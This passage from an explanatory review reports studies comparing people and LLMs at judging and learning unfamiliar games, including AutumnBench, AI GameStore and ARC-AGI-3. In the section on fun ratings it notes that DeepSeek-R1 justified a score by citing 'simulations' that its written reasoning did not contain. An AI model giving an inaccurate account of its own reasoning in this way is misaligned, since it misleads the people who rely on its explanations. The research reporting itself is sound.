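The Intuitive Gamer matched people almost as well as the split-half ceiling allows. When 302 people played some of the games against one another, it also predicted beginners' moves best in most of them. These results suggest that people's errors are systematic and come partly from looking only a short way ahead. The Intuitive Gamer did worse on games where completing a row loses.

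GPT-5's lower match with people may be partly due to how it interpreted the instructions, which asked what would happen if both players played "reasonably". GPT-5 may have taken that to mean "perfectly". When Collins and colleagues changed the word to "optimally", GPT-5's answers barely changed, while o3's moved about as close to perfect play as GPT-5's. So o3 could give either kind of answer, depending on the question. A more direct test would be to ask GPT-5 to predict what beginners would say.

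The better kind of answer depends on its use. Someone checking whether new rules favour one side needs the accurate answer, while a designer who wants to know if beginners will think the rules are fair needs the human-like one.

The Intuitive Gamer judges games by simulating matches, but LLMs often relied on comparisons with familiar games. When judging fairness, DeepSeek-R1 compared the game with another in 77% of its written reasoning and played out moves in only 15%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 83% and 44%. These percentages are approximate because the team used o3 to label the reasoning. OpenAI does not reveal its models' full reasoning, so the team could not check how o3 and GPT-5 reached their own answers.

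### Fun and mental effort

Fun is harder to judge because people must first decide what makes a game fun. They also disagree about it more, with a split-half ceiling of only 0.60. LLMs that answered immediately matched people's ratings poorly. Those that reasoned first generally did better, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people's ratings.

Part of the difference may come from what the models considered. Their written reasoning almost always covered how challenging or strategically rich a game was. It covered whether the game was balanced in 56% of cases for GPT-4 and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 gave one four-in-a-row game a low score of 38 out of 100. One reason it gave was that "simulations" suggested the first player would win about 75% of the time, but its written reasoning contained no such simulations.

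The Intuitive Gamer's simulated matches predicted people's ratings fairly well. A formula combining a game's balance, its length and the advantage of careful play over random play reached an R² of 0.57. But the team fitted this formula to people's ratings, so the figure is not directly comparable with an LLM's. The game people rated most fun was played on a 5×5 board where three in a row loses.

The reasoning models did not seem to adjust how much they reasoned to suit the problem. They generally wrote far less when judging fun than when judging fairness, although fun involves more separate questions. They did not write noticeably more about games that differed more from noughts and crosses, and the amount they wrote had little to do with how close their answers were to people's or to perfect play. The Intuitive Gamer, by contrast, gets close to people's judgments while running about 700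 times faster than the Expert Gamer, which is useful for deciding whether a game is worth more thought.

It is unclear how far these results extend beyond games about making rows. Collins and colleagues also gave several LLMs variants of Hex, Reversi and Yavalath, and a cooperative version of noughts and crosses. Reasoning and non-reasoning models disagreed most about the cooperative games, but the team had no human judgments to compare with the models' judgments.

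There appears to be no published rerun of the 121 games with models from 2026. The nearest newer evidence comes from *CoBG* (2026), which tested whether models could write reviews of real board games that raise the same points as real players' reviews. GPT-5.4 covered 65.2% of the players' opinions. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, covered 23.9% at first and 73.5% after further training on player reviews. Training on people's opinions may therefore help a model match those opinions more than general ability does, at least for published games that people have already played.

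## Learning new games by playing them

In the 2025 study, people and models read the rules of board games before judging them. Tenenbaum and his coauthors have also tested players who must work out how a game works while playing it.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), with Tenenbaum as one of two senior authors, make the case for such tests in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. They argue that most tests of world models check what a system has already learned from a large dataset, whereas people quickly build new models from little experience. AI systems that beat people at Go or Atari games typically practised the same game for millions or billions of moves. Ying and colleagues propose measuring how much experience a player needs, such as the number of attempts it takes to reach the average human score.

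They describe this kind of learning with Bayes' rule, which NIPE also used to infer which trophy Alice wanted. Here the player infers the rules of a game, and experience with other games determines which rules seem likely at first. For example, a player who sees a door open just after picking up a key will suspect that the key opens it, because keys open doors in many games. A good player also looks for informative evidence, and could restart the game and leave the key alone to see whether the door ever opens.

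Ying and colleagues set three requirements for the games. Their structure must be new, so a familiar game with a different maze is not enough. Ordinary people must find them intuitive and learnable. The collection must also be diverse. Some games should be about physics and others about what another player wants, and only some should come with instructions. A game stops being new once players know it, so Ying and colleagues propose continually generating new ones.

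The second requirement favours people because it selects games that suit human assumptions about how things work. That is reasonable for measuring adaptation to a human world, but if people did better on such games, it would not show that they learn every kind of unfamiliar system faster. Ying and colleagues also leave open whether success in games carries over to real situations, and whether a system could adapt this quickly without a world model.

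### Exploring without a goal

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), a team of eleven that included Tenenbaum, followed these requirements when they built AutumnBench, which they describe in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds in which coloured objects follow hidden rules. Some imitate plant growth or sandcastles, and others are strategy games. Seventeen of the 43 worlds involve chance.

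In the first phase, the player explores a world by clicking on squares and pressing arrow keys. There is no goal or score, and the player can restart at any time and decides when to stop. The player knows which kind of test will follow but not its details. The second phase is one of three tests, which makes 129 tasks in all:

- **Prediction:** The player watches a sequence with some parts hidden, then chooses from six options what the hidden part of the last frame contains.
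- **Change detection:** One of the rules changes partway through, and the player must report when. A late report earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.
- **Planning:** The player must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without restarting.

In one world, for example, adding a grey block lowers a balloon. A player who has learned this can predict where the balloon will be, notice if blocks stop affecting it, or use blocks to bring it down. Ordinary game scores are a weaker test of this knowledge, since a player can win by repeating a lucky sequence of moves.

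The team tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3. People scored higher than the models in every world and on all three tests.

People also explored differently from the models. Resets made up 12.5% of the distinct actions people took, and waiting made up about as much, while the two together came to less than 7% for every model. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter might when changing one thing at a time. Models did this much less. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use resets to test hypotheses, but they note that their data cannot show that resets caused the better scores.

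Models also often kept a rule after seeing evidence against it. In the prediction tests, they sometimes recognised that the new sequence contradicted what they had learned but still answered according to the old rule.

Some of the difference in exploration may come from the interface. People saw a moving display, and doing nothing for a fraction of a second counted as a wait. Models read each grid as lists of colour names, had unlimited time and had to choose to wait. The resets are better evidence of a difference in exploration, because both people and models had to choose them.

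The human score is a bigger problem. About 20 people attempted each task, and the team used their 80th-percentile score because some online participants seemed to make little effort. Players either pass or fail each prediction or planning task, so the human score on these tasks is a perfect 1 even if only five of the 20 succeed. Each model had a single attempt. A model as good as the typical participant could therefore appear far behind, so the results show a gap between models and fairly successful people. The models' scores also depended on the wording of their instructions, although the gap stayed large with every wording the team tried.

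In 18 of the worlds, scores did not rise steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive. Warrier and colleagues took this as a sign of limitations that more computing power would not remove. This is weak evidence, since the five models differed in much more than cost.

### Two minutes with a popular game

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), with Tenenbaum as senior author, adapted popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam for *AI GAMESTORE*. They selected 100 games that suited short sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each, and team members played these versions and asked for corrections. The new versions had different layouts and levels, so a model that had read about the original game could not simply recall a solution.

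The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played for the same amount of game time. The game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots and chose key presses for the next second. The model could keep notes between turns.

The team set the median human score on each game to 100. The top-scoring model, GPT-5.2, averaged about 8.5, though the top six models were too close to rank reliably. This average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, which gives more weight to very low scores than an ordinary average does. Because a single zero would make the mean zero, the team counted any score below 1 as 1.

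For example, suppose a model scores 1 on 35% of the games and 27 on the other 65%. Its geometric mean is

1^0.35 × 27^0.65 ≈ 8.5,

while its ordinary average is about 18. The choice of minimum matters too. If the lowest scores had counted as 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would have been about 3.8. The real scores had a similar pattern. Models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human median on the others, with a few wins on easy games. "8.5% of the human level" therefore combines many near-total failures with a smaller but still large gap elsewhere.

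In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game does not allow. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped.

To check whether the models lost because they reacted too slowly, Ying and colleagues looked only at games that needed little precise timing, such as puzzles and turn-based games. The models still averaged between 5.9 and 8.2, which is good evidence that slow reactions were not the main problem. The interface could have affected their scores in other ways, since a model had to commit to a full second of key presses before seeing what the first one did.

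AI GameStore is also only a partial test of the novel-games proposal, because the models received a description of each game and few of the games depended on finding hidden rules. The researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required this, and the average was about 0.5. The models' low scores mainly show that they played unfamiliar games badly, not that they were slow to discover how a game works.

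Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 on ten of the games when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9 on the same games with the standard software. The newer model and the new software may each have contributed to the higher score.

### Finding the rules about as fast as people

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026), a study of games with hidden rules, gave a more favourable picture of reasoning models. It used existing recordings of 32 people who had learned simple video games inside a brain scanner. The games showed objects as coloured squares, and nobody explained what the objects did. The researchers, who included Tenenbaum, gave the same twelve games to eight reasoning models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The models received each object's colour and position as text and could look back over everything that had happened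 so far.

The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Botos and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of step counts on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 0.65 for the least human-like model. It was above 3 for two conventional game-learning systems, which learn through long trial and error.

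The comparison favored the models in some ways. They received general hints about how such games work and had no time limit, while people had 60 seconds per level. The measure also depends on the first win, so it leaves out levels that a model never won. Such failures were common. People solved 75% of the levels they attempted, while the best model solved 65% and the worst solved 11%. DeepSeek V4-Pro was not among the three models that solved the most levels, even though its timing was the closest to people's.

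People also replayed levels they had won more efficiently than the models did. They took a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. Models in AutumnBench similarly held on to disproved rules. Repeating the exact route was less common in larger Alibaba models and almost never happened with DeepSeek's, so it does not seem to be a permanent weakness of LLMs.

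The study therefore qualifies the AutumnBench result. Some reasoning models found enough of the rules to win at a human pace, though on fewer levels. Winning is less demanding than AutumnBench's test because a player needs only the rules that matter for the goal.

The researchers fed the models the game states that people had seen during brain scans, and used the models' internal activity to predict the scan readings. These predictions correlated with the readings about ten times as strongly as predictions from the conventional systems did, although the best correlations were only about 0.07 to 0.10. The researchers recorded the models' activity before the models had written any reasoning, and removing 90% of the game history hardly changed the result. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, so it is not evidence that models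 plan or learn as people do.

### From below 1% to 100% in 2026

Much stronger models have appeared since these studies, and the best evidence about them comes from ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet, a coauthor of the novel-games proposal, introduced this benchmark in March 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs it. Players are given small abstract games without instructions or a stated goal. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people.

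At launch, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often learned correctly what one action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, the highest score so far, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

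Five days later, OpenAI argued that the official testing software was holding its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes for GPT-5.6. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available as it played, and the other condensed long conversations so that the model could keep playing. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and their cost. Software built specifically for the benchmark was still not allowed.

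GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September depended heavily on the software used to test it. With the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A low score with the standard software can therefore reflect lost memory as well as poor learning.

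Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and 100% for GPT-6.2 a week later. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the software that preserves its reasoning.

The best models also needed little experience. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is harder to beat than the typical participant's performance.

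ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best person on each level. It switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unrealistic standard, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The April change made high scores easier to get but can't explain the later rise, since models still scored below 1% in May.

GPT-6 Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did, by the measure in the novel-games proposal. This disproves any general claim that LLMs cannot quickly build a usable model of an unfamiliar game. It also makes the 2025 gap on AutumnBench look more like a limitation of those models than of the whole approach. However, the measure leaves out thinking time, so a model can reason at length between actions without lowering its score.

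In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs that modelled particular games and checked their predictions against what happened. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, another team's coding agent had scored 99.0% on the public games in July by writing a model of each game in Python, testing it and using it to plan. Its developers could study those games in advance, so the score is not directly comparable with results on hidden ones. Modelling games in code is close to the method of the hybrids in Tenenbaum's earlier studies, except that the LLM also discovers the rules it writes down.

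ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what the proposal asked for. Its games have fixed goals and no randomness, and the player can take as long as it likes over each turn. Longer and more complicated games may be harder. Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex card game in which an expert player achieved about 20 of 21 objectives. All three models achieved far fewer, and a detailed strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. However, the expert already knew the game, and newer models may do better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 four months before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it.
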